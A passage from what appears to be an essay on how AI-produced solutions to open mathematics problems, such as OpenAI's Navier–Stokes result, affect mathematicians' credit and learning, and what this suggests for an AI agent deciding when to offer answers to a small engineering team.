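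The opponents' case is also weaker if the proof is unreadable, because mathematicians still have most of the work of understanding it to do and can still look for a better one. They do lose the chance to be first, and the credit and motivation that come with it. Whether this matters in the long run depends partly on how universities reward people. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving credit for independent proofs and partial results even when AI has produced something similar. It also suggests that departments might let job applicants leave out their future research plans, to protect those who fear that someone will use AI to solve their problem.

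These reforms would protect careers better than they would protect practice at solving problems. A department can credit a student for an independent proof, but a student who knows the answer is online may struggle to spend six months looking for their own. Many people in the earlier experiments asked an AI for answers when they could, but none of those experiments involved research mathematics, where a student may learn a great deal by analyzing a proof they couldn't have found.

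OpenAI says it works on open problems to help scientists advance research that benefits everyone, to test its models during development, and to inform the world about how fast AI is progressing. It did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for its Navier–Stokes result. Open problems have an advantage as tests because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. The public has an interest in knowing what unreleased models can do. But these results are also useful advertising, and OpenAI put its resources into the Millennium problems only after it heard that someone else had solved some of them.

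A company that needs to test its models could agree with mathematicians to leave certain problems alone for a year or two, particularly small ones that suit students, and use others instead. Nobody would have to own the reserved problems, just as a teacher doesn't own the questions in a textbook. But a list of reserved problems would show everyone which problems an AI might be able to solve, and people who disagreed with the list could ignore it. The Leiden Declaration accepts that some delay may be worthwhile, but Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration barely addresses cases where progress itself is at stake. For example, if a theorem's shortest proof is billions of lines long, reserving the theorem for people would mean never proving it.

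### What carries over to an agent in a group

The clearest lesson is that a company can delay publishing a solution, but once it publishes, it can't give anyone else the chance to solve the problem first. Withdrawing the paper wouldn't help, because people would have read it or would know that a solution exists. If delay does little harm, waiting keeps more options open, as a hint does in the engineers' chat. Navier–Stokes had been open for about 90 years, so a few months spent consulting mathematicians and rewriting the proof would probably have done the public little harm, though OpenAI might have lost its claim to be first.

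The case also shows that people can react just to hearing that an answer exists, as the engineers might if their agent said it had a possible cause. When OpenAI said it had many unpublished results, anyone working on a problem that might be among them had a reason to stop. If an agent wants to know whether people would like its help with an optional problem, it should ask before it starts, while they can still choose to work without an answer already existing. The engineers' agent can't always do this, because it may notice the cause while doing something they asked for.

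One incident in the early-career survey is closer to the engineers' situation than the Millennium problems are. A research group had agreed to use little AI in its work and none to generate ideas. The group described its work to a visiting student, who later privately sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems without warning. People and agents can follow a standing rule only if they know about it, so the group would have had to tell visitors about the agreement before describing its work.

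Other parts of the case don't apply to an agent working with a small team. OpenAI's employees chose the problems, started the agents and decided when to publish, so the episode is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it made those choices itself. It also affected a whole profession of thousands of mathematicians, with no membership list and no one who could consent for all of them. Problems of representation also arise among five engineers, but they are far less severe because all five can answer the same question in a morning.

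The engineers also have only one agent, so if it steps back, their problem stays open until one of them solves it. A company that leaves an open problem alone can't guarantee that mathematicians will get to solve it, because another company, or a student with an AI subscription, may do so the following week. The rumours that led OpenAI to start work on Navier–Stokes gave it a reason to expect that others wouldn't hold back.
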